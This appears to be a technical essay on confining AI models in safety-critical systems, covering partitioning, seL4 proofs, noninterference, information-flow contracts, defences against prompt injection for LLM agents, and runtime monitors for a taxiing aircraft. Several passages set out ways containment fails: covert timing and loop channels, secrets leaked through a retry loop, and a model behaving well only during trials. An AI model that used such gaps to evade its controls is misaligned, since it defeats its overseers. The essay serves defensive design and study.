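In *integrated modular avionics*, several functions share computers and networks, so hardware and software have to recreate the isolation that separate computers used to provide. Rushby distinguishes space partitioning from time partitioning. Space partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, or commanding its private devices. Time partitioning prevents that software from affecting the service another partition gets from shared resources, including how quickly and regularly it gets it.

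Space partitioning usually relies on a memory management unit, a circuit that checks each memory access against tables. A trusted program called the kernel fills in the tables so that the partitions' memory areas do not overlap, except in areas reserved for messages. A fixed schedule that gives each partition its own slots on the processor is the easiest method of time partitioning to check. Networks need similar protection, because one faulty computer could transmit constantly and keep the others from communicating. Engineers add independent "guardian" devices that block any transmission outside the sender's slot.

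Partitioning also affects how much evidence the software needs. Without it, a fault in a minor program could disable the most critical function on the same computer, so engineers have to hold both to the same standard. A neural network sharing a computer with the flight controls without partitioning would have to meet the standard for flight controls.

Besides the Gold Standard of separate computers, Rushby gives an alternative version in which other partitions must not affect the behaviour or performance of the software in a partition at all. A supplier could then test a program with the other partitions empty and know that it would run identically on the full system. Taken literally, this requirement would forbid programs to send each other data. Rushby (2003), in *Partitioning and Protection*, cites a distinction from certification guidance. Component X is "strictly protected" from Y if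 nothing Y does affects X's operation, and "safely protected" if nothing Y does affects X's safety properties. Strict protection corresponds to noninterference, and safe protection to bounded effect.

Rushby (2011) explains in *Composing Safe Systems* that partitioning alone can assure only properties about the absence of information flow. For example, it can force all data from a secret partition to an unclassified one to pass through a program that removes the secrets, but engineers still have to show that the program removes them. Similarly, partitioning can force every number from the model through the clip, but a separate proof has to show that the clip computes the right limits. Engineers must also configure the partitions correctly, and the configuration of an integrated avionics system can run to many megabytes.

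### What the seL4 proofs cover

A *separation kernel* is a minimal kernel that specialises in partitioning. Some of the strongest evidence for software that isolates programs concerns seL4, a small general-purpose kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes machine-checked proofs that, in certain configurations, the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification says and nothing more. For some configurations there are also proofs of three security properties:

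- *Integrity*: a program cannot modify data without authorisation.
- *Availability*: it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources.
- *Confidentiality*: it cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation.

Integrity matters most for the tank because it means that the model cannot rewrite the clip. But the proofs hold only if engineers set up the system correctly. If they give the model write access to the clip's memory, the kernel will let the model write there.

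The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists conditions that must hold for the proofs to apply. The hardware must work as modelled, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors must be correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must have put the kernel into a proper initial state. Devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, must be absent or well behaved. Graphics processors, on which many AI models run, normally access memory this way. Engineers who want the proofs to carry over must formally verify the drivers for such devices.

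The problems so far have come from these assumptions. Since completing the functional correctness proof in 2009, the developers have found no functional correctness defects in verified code, but have found small defects in every class of unverified code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors. The flaw also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the processor's cache maintenance operations are correct. Two common frameworks for building systems on seL4 do not give their components the permissions needed to trigger the flaw.

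The seL4 Foundation has announced that the company Proofcraft has completed seL4's confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) lists verification for multicore processors as still in progress.

Timing channels are a larger gap. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where seL4 began, presented the first noninterference theorem for the C code of a general-purpose kernel, but the theorem did not cover timing channels, and the confidentiality proofs still don't. Two programs with separate memory may share a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. One program can then signal to the other by slowing it down, which is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

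*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes how a kernel could block timing channels by giving each program its own part of the cache. Where hardware does not allow that, the kernel could clear the shared state whenever it switches programs, then wait until a fixed time before starting the next one. Most modern processors lack some of the features this requires, although an experimental platform developed with ETH Zürich now has them. The proof that seL4 blocks timing channels is unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that the original plan would have broken existing proofs in more than 685 places.

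Engineers who want confinement in the sense of noninterference, perhaps to stop a model from leaking customers' data, cannot ignore this gap. When confinement means bounded effect, the greater danger is that the clip runs late. Sillitoe points out that a verified kernel behaves as specified, but not necessarily in time, and a reading only one step old was enough to flood the tank.

To fully connect a proof about the clip's program to the proofs about the kernel, engineers also need proofs of what the kernel guarantees each time the program calls it. Sison notes that the existing proofs do not show that the kernel does everything its manual leads developers to expect. Calls that wait for another program are especially difficult to verify, though his group has almost completed proofs for some of them.

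### Coupling through the physical process

Even perfect partitioning affects only computers and networks. Rushby warns that components can also harm each other through the physical systems they control. For example, the doors of a thrust reverser must not move while the engine's thrust is above flight idle, a low setting. An engine controller that raises the thrust while the doors are moving creates this hazard without sending any message to the reverser's software, so a memory management unit cannot prevent it.

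Two components can disturb each other even when neither is faulty. On many aircraft the autothrottle manages the engines' thrust and the autopilot manages the pitch angle, although a change in either affects the other. Rushby quotes an account by Lambregts in which the autothrottle constantly upset the autopilot's control of the flight path and vice versa, especially in turbulence. Two AI models that separately managed the cooling and the workload of a data centre could disturb each other in the same way, even with no direct connection between them.

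Contracts can handle such a coupling once engineers know about it. Rushby, in *Beyond Integration*, argues that the notion of an interface must expand to include assumptions about the controlled process. The engine controller's contract could then limit the thrust whenever the doors are moving. But Rushby sees "no avoiding the need for holistic analysis" to discover the coupling. Safety engineers look for hazards across the whole aircraft and add their findings to the definition of safe function for each controller. The piecewise proofs can therefore be only as complete as this analysis.

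### Isolation for AI agents

Language-model agents make isolation a practical problem for AI companies because the model chooses actions, such as running code or calling other programs. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that these agents also read files, browse the web and act over long periods, so unsafe text is no longer the only danger.

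One survey of research on agents up to June 2026 organises the work around five boundaries, which separate the agent from its users, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the outside environment. In this scheme, each interface has a contract that limits the trust, authority, capabilities and stored state that may pass through it. Information can cross a boundary safely as long as it stays within those limits. If a failure crosses several boundaries, the survey classifies it by the first one it broke.

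This notion of isolation is broader than partitioning. At the boundaries with tools and execution, software outside the model can block an action. At the boundary with the environment, isolation depends largely on whether the model treats the text of a web page as information or as instructions. Once the page and the user's request are both in the model's input, no memory management unit can keep them apart. Their separation depends on the behaviour of the component that engineers want to contain, and Rushby's external enforcement is meant to avoid that dependence. Engineers can still limit the consequences at the later boundaries, where the model's decisions become actions.

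Failures can also spread from agent to agent when one forwards a corrupted result to another or stores it in shared memory for later use. Jing and colleagues conclude that robustness at one interface does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, yet many benchmarks still test single boundaries. They add that the field lacks stable definitions of authority, trust and privilege for complete workflows. Without these definitions, engineers will struggle to specify an agent's normal guarantees, let alone the weaker ones it should fall back to after a failure.

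## Can a contract say that the model has no influence outside its subsystem?

Engineers who cannot specify how an agent may misbehave could require that nothing outside its subsystem changes, whatever the agent does. This stronger requirement is noninterference in the sense of Goguen and Meseguer.

Computer scientists mostly use noninterference to keep secrets. Observers can learn what a user did only if something they see depends on it. The same definition also limits influence, so restrictions on information flow can protect integrity as well as confidentiality, as Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues point out in *Information-Flow Interfaces* (2020). McLean also includes availability in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994).

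Researchers call users with secrets "high" and observers "low". To limit an AI model's influence, engineers treat the untrusted model as "high" and everything outside its subsystem as "low".

### Comparing two runs

Suppose a model can send one bit, and a lamp stands outside its subsystem. With all other inputs the same, the lamp is off in a run where the model sends 0 and on in a run where it sends 1. Neither run alone shows that the model influences the lamp, but comparing them does.

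For a system without randomness, the requirement is short. Write $x(t)$ for all inputs in a trace $t$ except the model's, and $o(t)$ for everything observable outside. Then any two traces $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the system must satisfy

$$x(t_1) = x(t_2) \;\Rightarrow\; o(t_1) = o(t_2).$$

The formula leaves out what the model sends, so the model may send different things in the two traces. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) uses a condition of this form and classifies it as "2-safety", because refuting it takes two traces.

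An ordinary contract cannot express this requirement, because its condition $M \cap A \subseteq G$ checks each trace separately. A system with only one possible trace meets the requirement, because there is no second trace to compare. A contract equivalent to noninterference would therefore have to accept every one-trace system, so every trace in $A$ would have to be in $G$. But then every system would satisfy the contract, including the one in which the model switches the lamp.

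An ordinary contract can still ensure noninterference by demanding more than necessary, for example "the lamp is always off" or "the controller always uses a target of 22 degrees". But such a contract has to specify how the rest of the system responds to every input other than the model's, which is hard to write down for a whole car or data centre.

### Refinement can destroy the guarantee

The two-run test is too strict for systems that involve chance. A lamp that flickers at random fails it even if it isn't connected to the model, because the same inputs can give different results. Noisy sensors cause the same problem.

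*Generalised noninterference*, which Daryl McCullough introduced in the 1980s, tolerates chance. It requires that whatever the outside can observe under one behaviour of the model is also possible under any other. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it as a formula over three traces. Let $m(t)$ be what the model sends. For all traces $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the system, there must be a trace $t_3$ of the system with

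$$m(t_3) = m(t_1), \qquad x(t_3) = x(t_2), \qquad o(t_3) = o(t_2).$$

The flickering lamp passes this test because it can be on or off whether the model sends 0 or 1. An implementer could keep only two of these four combinations, "0 and off" and "1 and on". This is a legitimate refinement because the specification permitted both, but the lamp now displays the model's bit.

McLean made the same point with a larger system. A specification that permits every trace reveals nothing, since any low-level behaviour is possible alongside any high-level one. One implementation repeats each high-level input as a low-level output one step later. It refines the specification because it adds no new traces, but it reveals every high-level input. An implementation can also leak by adding channels that aren't in the specification, but McLean points out that removing possible outputs is enough to cause a leak.

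This undermines one of the main reasons to use contracts, which is to let suppliers refine their parts independently. If the contract specifies only that the lamp may be on or off, a supplier is free to wire it to the model. McLean found conditions under which refinement is safe, but he describes them as very restrictive.

The two-run test avoids this problem, because removing traces cannot create a new pair that conflicts. According to Finkbeiner, checking it also needs very little memory, whereas checking generalised noninterference can need an amount that grows polynomially with the size of the system's model. Engineers can often use the stricter two-run test even when the system has some randomness, by treating the random numbers or sensor noise as one more input in $x(t)$.

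### Side by side, in sequence and in loops

A system may fail such a test even if every component passes it. McLean studied components that are unconnected, connected in sequence, or connected in a feedback loop.

He also proposed a stronger property called *separability*. It requires that combining everything the model sends and receives in one trace with everything that happens outside in another always gives a possible trace. The system then behaves as if the model and the outside ran on two separate machines.

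Connecting components side by side or in sequence preserves both separability and generalised noninterference. Connecting them in a loop also preserves separability, but does not always preserve generalised noninterference. McLean's results for sequences contained one error, about a weaker property called generalised noninference, which requires only that the outside could have seen the same thing if the model had sent nothing. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) explains that connecting components in sequence does not always preserve this property, and that McLean had relied on a hidden assumption about which traces he could combine. McLean corrected the result in 1996.

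The failure in loops matters for AI because control systems are loops. For example, the sensors in the cooling system measure the effects of the system's own earlier actions.

McCullough found a small example in which a loop breaks generalised noninterference. In a slightly simplified version, two relay programs, A and B, handle the model's messages and each sends on every message it receives. An operator outside can request a status check. A relay that holds no message when it handles the request may report "idle", but it does not have to.

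Each relay passes the test on its own. If the operator sees an idle report, the model may have sent nothing, or the relay may already have sent on all the messages. If the operator sees no report, the relay may be holding a message, or it may have been empty and simply not reported. The model's behaviour therefore never rules out anything the operator could see. (If an implementer made the reports compulsory, a missing report would give the model away. This would be another harmful refinement.)

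Now suppose A sends its messages to B, and B sends its messages to A. The operator's request goes to A, which hands it to B. Both relays check their status at that moment.

1. If the model sends nothing, both relays are empty, so both may report "idle".
2. If the model sends one message, the relays pass it back and forth forever. Assuming that transfers take no time, exactly one relay holds it at the handover.
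3. That relay cannot report "idle", so the operator never sees two idle reports.

By sending a single message, the model has prevented an event outside its subsystem that would otherwise have been possible.

McLean also worked out the probabilities for a case where an empty relay reports half of the time. Without a message, two idle reports arrive in 25 per cent of checks, and no report arrives in another 25 per cent. With a message that is equally likely to be in either relay, two reports never arrive, and no report arrives in 50 per cent of checks. The model can use this difference to send the operator about a sixth of a bit per check. Each relay on its own might be so fast that the operator never finds a message in it, so the loop can create a channel that neither relay had.

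Generalised noninterference requires a third trace that combines two others. In a loop, A and B must produce outputs that are acceptable inputs for each other at every step, so many of the required combinations do not exist.

### Repairing the loop

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes as long as there is no feedback. To preserve it when there is feedback, they put a delay into every loop that carries high-level messages, as Mantel (2002) describes in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*. The delay holds each message until after the next low-level event. In the example, the message can then be in the delay while both relays report "idle". Circular promises about safety properties likewise became sound with a delay of one step.

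Zakinthinos and Lee later found that loops of at least three components are safe even without a delay. With relays A, B and C, the operator's request passes from A to B and then from B to C. The message can be in C during the first handover and move to A before the second, so all three relays may report "idle". But these repairs only restore which patterns are possible, and the message may still change how often the operator sees each one.

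McCullough strengthened the property instead of changing the loop. According to Mantel, McCullough's *restrictiveness* was the first property of this kind to be preserved under every form of composition. Johnson and Thayer then found a weaker property, forward correctability, that is also preserved. Suppose somebody adds or deletes one of the model's messages immediately before an outside input. Generalised noninterference lets the system compensate by changing what it sends to the model. Forward correctability allows this only after the outside input has arrived. Mantel found a property that is also preserved under composition but is weaker still, and therefore easier to verify.

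Separability is simpler than any of these, but it also stops the outside from influencing the model. A cooling model that receives thermometer readings on its own channel fails separability, because the readings from one run need not match the temperatures in another. Zakinthinos and Lee's "perfect security property" lets the model's inputs depend on the outside but prevents any flow from the model to the outside. They proved that composition preserves this property and that any weaker property would let some information through, but their proofs cover only which behaviors are possible and do not account for probability.

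Mantel's results also help engineers who cannot analyse a neural network. A component that takes part in no externally visible event automatically satisfies most of these properties, although some also require it to accept any input at any time. Engineers may therefore attach even a program they suspect of being malicious without verifying it. They still have to verify every component that handles both the model's messages and visible events, such as a program that logs the model's proposals and also reports to an operator.

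### Proving it at a boundary

In *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, Guttman and Rowe (2015) treat a system as a graph in which components send messages along channels. A *cut* is a set of channels that every path between a source and an observer crosses. They proved that if observations on the cut reveal nothing about the source, observations anywhere beyond the cut reveal nothing about it either.

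"Reveal nothing" means that every possible behaviour of the source is compatible with every possible observation. To prove the principle, we pick any source behaviour and any run in which the distant observer makes a given observation. Since the cut reveals nothing, a second run has that source behaviour and the same events on the cut. We then combine the source's side of the second run with the far side of the first. The two halves agree on the cut, and apart from the cut's own channels, no component has channels on both sides. Each component therefore does exactly what it did in one of the two runs, so the combination is a possible run with the chosen source behaviour and the given observation.

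The principle also covers limited flows. Guttman and Rowe imagine a company that sells detailed weather data to airlines and a coarse version to radio stations. If only the coarse version crosses the cut, nobody beyond it can recover the details. In their other main example, a company network sits behind two routers that discard any internet packets that don't meet certain rules, so the discarded packets cannot affect any computer inside. An engineer could limit what a model sends to a data centre in the same way.

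A related theorem lets engineers replace everything beyond the cut, as long as the replacement does not cause events on the cut that were impossible before. Guttman and Rowe used it to extend a result about one polling precinct, whose ballot box conceals who voted for whom, to an election with many precincts. Similarly, a proof about the boundary of a model's subsystem can still hold after changes to the rest of the data centre. But AI companies more often want to replace the model, which is on the source's side of the cut. Guttman and Rowe note that changes on that side need a different theorem.

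The principle also requires the channels to stay fixed, or at least the cut to remain a cut throughout the run. An agent that can open new network connections may violate this. Encryption does not count as a limit on flow, because a component beyond the cut may have the key. The definition is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish influence from reaction. If a model always responds to a thermometer in the same way, anyone who sees the reading can work out the response, and the model fails the test even if it affects nothing. Engineers can avoid this by describing the model as a component that might send anything at any time, which suits an untrusted model anyway.

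### Contracts that forbid flows

Bartocci and colleagues developed a contract theory for information flow. Each interface contains three lists of forbidden flows, such as "the key must not influence the data bus". The assumption lists flows that the environment must not create, the guarantee lists flows that the component must not create, and the *property* lists flows that must not arise when the component and environment are connected.

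They needed this extra list because sometimes neither side is to blame for a leak. Their example is an immobiliser, a device that stops thieves from starting a car without its electronic key. The secret key must never reach the car's shared data bus. One version of the interface has the component guarantee that it creates no flow from the key to the bus, and the key still gets there in three steps:

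1. The component sends the key to a debug port.
2. The environment passes data from the debug port to the engine computer.
3. The component passes data from the engine computer to the bus.

The interface permits each of these steps, so its assumption and guarantee together do not ensure the property, and the interface is ill-formed under the theory. Engineers can close this path by forbidding any one of the steps. If the key is a model's output and the bus leads to the brakes, the example describes a model that influences the brakes through a diagnostic log that another program reads.

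In this theory, a refined interface must keep every restriction on flows inside the component and may add more, but it may forbid fewer flows in the environment. Bartocci and colleagues proved that, under these rules, separate teams can safely refine their parts without consulting each other. The restrictions may also change with the system's mode. In their immobiliser example, everything may flow to the debug port in debug mode.

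The theory achieves this by working only with lists and not examining the programs, so someone has to show by other means that a program has no flow from one variable to another. This can rarely be shown for a neural network, since each output usually depends on all the inputs. The useful entries will mostly be about the conventional software around the model.

### Contracts about whole components

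Hypercontracts can express noninterference directly. A hypercontract consists of a set of environments and a set of implementations. Incer and colleagues use sets of acceptable components instead of sets of acceptable traces, so whether a component satisfies a contract can depend on how its traces compare with each other.

Their running example is a system with a public input $P$, a secret input $S$ and an output $O$. For users without special privileges, $O$ may depend only on $P$. One existing part computes a function $f(P)$ correctly whenever $S = 0$, and another does so whenever $S \neq 0$. The engineer wants to know what to add. The quotient, which gave the specification of the missing controller in the tank example, also exists for hypercontracts. One component that meets the resulting specification is a selector that passes on the first part's result when $S = 0$ and the second's otherwise.

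The output is then always $f(P)$. The selector uses the secret in every run, but the secret doesn't affect the output. A model could take the place of the secret by choosing which of two computers performs a calculation. If each computer is reliable whenever the model chooses it, the model affects which computer is used but not the result.

Arbitrary sets of components are usually too large to write down. For requirements that still hold when traces are removed, such as the two-run test, a hypercontract can sometimes list only the largest acceptable components. Even then, the lists can grow quickly. Dividing a set with ten largest components by another with ten can produce a set with up to $10^{10}$ largest components.

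### Programs that call a language model

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved their noninterference theorem for the LLMbda calculus. This small programming language has commands to prompt a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code the model writes. Every value can carry labels such as "untrusted" or "secret", and results inherit the labels of the data that went into them. A conversation carries the labels of all the messages the program has sent in it. A tool that makes payments, for example, can refuse a request because of its labels.

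Labels are easy to track incorrectly. Garby and colleagues describe a flaw in CaMeL, an earlier defence for AI agents. A program can set a public variable to "rich" and then change it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A later step can then send that value to an attacker.

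The central theorem of the LLMbda calculus covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Roughly, if an observer is not allowed to see the data behind a label, changing that data does not change what the observer is likely to see. The authors checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorems also apply to the actual interpreter that calls the model, so engineers do not need a new proof for each agent.

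The guarantee is *probabilistic*, meaning it compares probabilities rather than possibilities, so it excludes signals like the change in how often idle reports occur. This matters for language models because they can produce almost any text with a tiny probability. A possibilistic guarantee would still hold if a malicious web page raised the probability of a harmful answer from one in a billion to near certainty.

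The guarantee is also *termination-insensitive*, so it does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. Leaking one bit per run this way may be harmless, but a loop can leak many. CaMeL's label tracking runs inside an ordinary retry loop, and a secret can determine whether the security policy blocks an attempt. An attacker who adapts each attempt to the result of the last can extract the whole secret bit by bit. Engineers who put a verified LLMbda program inside an unverified loop could recreate this leak.

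Strict noninterference would also prevent many useful actions. An assistant could not pay an invoice that arrived by email, because the amount would come from untrusted data. The calculus therefore has an "endorse" command that lets a program treat chosen data as trusted. This weakens the guarantee about untrusted influence, but a second theorem shows that the guarantee about secrets still holds, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Reviewers can find every use of "endorse" in the code, but they must still judge whether each one is justified.

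An agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in data. The agent was about as useful as CaMeL with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning on those checks halves CaMeL's usefulness.

These theorems limit the effects that labelled data can have through the model, but not behaviour that originates in the model itself. If a program sends only trusted text to a model with a hidden defect, the conversation carries no warning label, so the tools' label checks do not block the response. Engineers who distrust the model itself can label all its responses as untrusted, but then every useful action needs an endorsement.

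### What would a model without influence be good for?

A trial run is useful only if somebody reads the model's log. If engineers install the model because its proposals looked good, those proposals have influenced the data centre. Showing the engineers only a "pass" or "fail" does not solve this, because a "pass" is enough to get a model installed even if it behaves well only during trials.

A model can also be useful through effects that the contract does not count as observations. The model that chooses between two computers might save electricity or time without changing any answer. The proof then holds only because the engineers left electricity and time out of $o(t)$. An overheated computer or a late answer could still disturb the components they wanted to protect.

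This option is not available for the cooling model. Noninterference can protect the fire alarms and door locks from the model, but for the cooling itself engineers need a contract that permits the model's influence and limits it.

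## What happens when other components use the model's output?

The simplest limit on a model's influence is a fixed range for its outputs. A range was enough for the toy cooling system, but not for the tank, which overflowed even though the model sent only permitted numbers. In most real systems, the output passes through other components before it has a physical effect. A controller turns it into a command, the command moves a machine, and the machine's new position determines the model's next input.

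### In range, but off the taxiway

Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A camera takes a picture, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues set out to guarantee that the aircraft always stays within 8 metres of the centre line and points within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

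TaxiNet's outputs always lie within these limits because the system rescales them, but this does not keep the aircraft within the limits. Suppose the aircraft is near the right edge and pointing right, but the network estimates that it is near the left edge and pointing left. Both estimates are in range, so the controller turns right, as designed, and the aircraft breaks one of the limits.

A stronger contract could state how each output must depend on the input. Much of the research on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft, concerned such properties. One requires the system's neural networks to advise a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

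Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead checked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, a drone that follows all advice immediately, and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Their program worked backwards from near-collisions (passes within 500 feet) and usually found a way to reach one in less than a minute. In one case the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back.

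A collision results from a series of outputs and the drone's response to each, so a property of single outputs cannot rule it out. The condition on the model therefore has to cover sequences of outputs.

### Leaving the network out

Three of the same researchers had proposed contracts for neural networks in 2018, in the paper about the car that must stop within three seconds, but they left open how to connect such contracts to the safety of the whole system. The 2023 study derives the condition on the network by analyzing the rest of the system without the network, the camera or the weather, and by allowing the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong.

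The simplest version of the model divides the taxiway into three bands. The centre band extends 2.7 metres either side of the line, and the left and right bands cover the rest. The model also classifies the heading as left, straight or right, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees. This gives nine possible estimates, and the controller responds to each with one of three commands. With perfect estimates the aircraft never breaks a limit, so any danger comes from wrong estimates.

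Păsăreanu and colleagues then computed the weakest assumption on the estimates in four steps:

1. **Compose with the error property.** Combine the controller and the aircraft into one graph of states and steps, with an extra error state for anything that breaks a limit. Hide the steps that the assumption should not mention, such as the steering commands.
2. **Propagate errors backwards.** If a hidden step or a change in the aircraft's position leads to an error, mark the state before it as an error too, because no estimate could prevent that step. Stop at steps that are estimates, since a different estimate might have avoided the error.
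3. **Determinise.** The same sequence of visible events can lead to several different states. Merge them into one, and mark it as an error if any of them is an error.
4. **Remove the error state.** First add a state without restrictions for sequences that can never occur. Then delete the error state and every step that leads to it.

The remaining sequences are those that guarantee safety, whichever network produces them. The method adapts an algorithm from *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002). The original algorithm propagated errors back over hidden steps only. The new version also propagates them over changes in the aircraft's position, because the network determines its estimate but cannot prevent those changes.

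For the three-band version, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states, while the assumption has only 7, one for each combination of band and heading that the aircraft can reach without breaking a limit. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, where all nine estimates are acceptable because a single wrong turn does no harm. If the controller turns right, the aircraft ends up in the right band, pointing right. Only a left turn is now safe, so the assumption permits only the estimates that cause one. After the left turn, the aircraft points straight ahead in the right band, and any command except a right turn is safe.

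A finer version has 101 bands and 303 possible estimates. Its model has 92,709 states, and a laptop computed the 301-state assumption in about 82 seconds. The calculation doesn't use the network, so the assumption would be the same for a network with a thousand times as many parameters. A more detailed model of the aircraft would make the calculation harder, and Păsăreanu and colleagues expect to need further simplifications for larger systems.

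### Why some wrong estimates are harmless

The assumption also yields separate rules for each true position. Write $p^*$ and $h^*$ for the aircraft's true band and heading, and $p$ and $h$ for the network's estimates. One of the rules is

$$(p^*,h^*)=(\text{right},\text{right}) \;\Rightarrow\; (p,h)\in\{(\text{right},\text{right}),\;(\text{right},\text{straight}),\;(\text{centre},\text{right})\}.$$

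Only the first of the three permitted estimates is correct. The other two are harmless because the aircraft needs to turn left, and the controller turns left in response to all three.

The difference matters for TaxiNet, whose estimate for an aircraft in this position is fully correct about 31 per cent of the time and acceptable about 74 per cent of the time. These figures are from the study's table of error rates, which treats errors in position and heading as independent. The table follows the method of *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) applied to bright and dark conditions separately.

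Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that a network that obeys all these rules also satisfies the assumption. Testers can check a rule on a single labelled image rather than a whole sequence, and developers could train a network to obey the rules rather than to give the exact position every time. But nobody could check every image the camera might take.

### What the monitor can see

The remaining option is a run-time monitor that blocks the system as soon as the estimates leave the permitted sequences. The aircraft uses a neural network because it can't measure its position directly, so the monitor can't compare each estimate with the true position, which would be ideal. The researchers therefore computed another assumption, defined only in terms of the estimates.

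Such a monitor is never more permissive than one that also observes the true position, and is usually stricter, because it must block every estimate that would be unsafe in any position the aircraft might be in. A monitor that observes the position only has to block the estimates that are unsafe there. Suppose the aircraft might be either in the right band pointing right or in the left band pointing left. One position requires a left turn and the other a right turn, so a monitor that doesn't observe the position has to block all nine estimates, even though each position has three safe ones. Merging states in the third step of the algorithm makes the monitor stricter in this way, and for some systems it leaves no permitted sequence.

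In the published TaxiNet model, the monitor loses no information because it can calculate the aircraft's true position from the estimates and the commands they cause. This is possible because the aircraft starts from a known position and each command has exactly one result. A program with the same information could steer the aircraft without a camera. On a real taxiway, wind and skidding would soon make the calculated position wrong, and the proof does not cover such disturbances.

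In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested several *shields*, which are monitors that block unsafe commands instead of unsafe estimates, on a similar model of the taxiing system. One existing design lists every position the aircraft might be in and permits a command only if it is safe in all of them. On the taxiing model, it blocked almost all runs from the first step.

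### Safe because it keeps stopping

A taxiing aircraft can stop when the monitor blocks an estimate. Păsăreanu describes this as "safe but prevents the system to operate" in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, her slides on the 2023 study. She and her colleagues calculated the probability of such a stop for two versions of the network. For both, it tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate version.

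Any network with a fixed chance of a forbidden estimate has this problem. If the chance is $p$ in every step, the probability of at least one stop in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an event has a 1 per cent chance of occurring at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it occurs at least once is 63 per cent after 100 steps and over 99 per cent after 500. If the chance per step is 0.01 per cent, the chance of at least one occurrence is still about 5 per cent after 500 steps.

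A parked aircraft never leaves the taxiway, so proving the safety property doesn't show that the aircraft will reach the gate. Engineers who care about availability need to state it as a further requirement, for example that the aircraft arrives within ten minutes, which may well depend on the network's accuracy. They also have to show that stopping is safe. A drone in flight cannot simply stop, and a data centre will overheat if its cooling stops.

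In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) simulated the taxiing task with a small wheeled robot. Their network returns a set of possible positions that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits only commands that are safe for every position in the set. A higher probability makes the sets larger, so the robot leaves the taxiway less often but gets stuck more often because no command is safe for every position. Both risks grow with the length of the run.

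Scarbro and Mangal measured this trade-off for different shields over runs of 20 steps. The results below use the settings that gave each shield its lowest failure rate. I calculated the last column from the others.

| What the shield uses | Failed | Got stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current estimate | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All estimates so far, with average error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
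| All estimates so far, with worst-case error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The shield with the fewest failures never completed a run, so judging shields by failure rate alone would rank a useless system first. The theoretical guarantee also weakens with every step. At a setting that guarantees a 95 per cent chance of safety at each step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent. In the simulations, 66 per cent of runs at that setting avoided failure.

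Correcting an estimate can be less disruptive than blocking it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated cars that use cameras to follow other vehicles in rain and fog. Their filter works out which true situations could have produced the network's estimate and gives the controller the most dangerous of them. The filter prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and made the corrected trips only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They ruled out always braking as a solution. They attribute the other 12 violations to errors in the sets of possible situations, which they learned from data. The filter therefore offers better availability than a strict monitor but a weaker guarantee.

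### Errors that grow along a chain

TaxiNet's estimates go straight to the controller. In a longer chain, each component may enlarge the errors it receives. A component's *gain* is the largest factor by which it can multiply an error in its input.

Suppose a camera model estimates the distance to the car in front with an error of at most 1 metre. Another component calculates how fast the gap is closing by comparing two estimates made half a second apart. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, the difference can be wrong by up to 2 metres and the speed by up to 4 metres per second. A planner then multiplies the speed by 3 seconds to predict how much the gap will shrink, so its prediction can be wrong by up to 12 metres. Both components calculate correctly, but their gains of 4 and 3 together multiply the maximum error by 12.

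For a chain of $n$ components with gains $g_1,\dots,g_n$, an initial error of at most $e_0$ leads to a final error of at most

$$e_n \le g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n\, e_0.$$

Ten components with a gain of 1.5 can multiply an error by 58, whereas ten with a gain of 0.5 reduce it to a thousandth of its size. If a component adds an error of its own, the later components multiply that too.

In a loop, the same error can pass through the same components again and again. Let $g$ be the combined gain of one trip round the loop, and let each trip add a new error of at most $d$. Then

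$$e_{t+1} \le g\,e_t + d.$$

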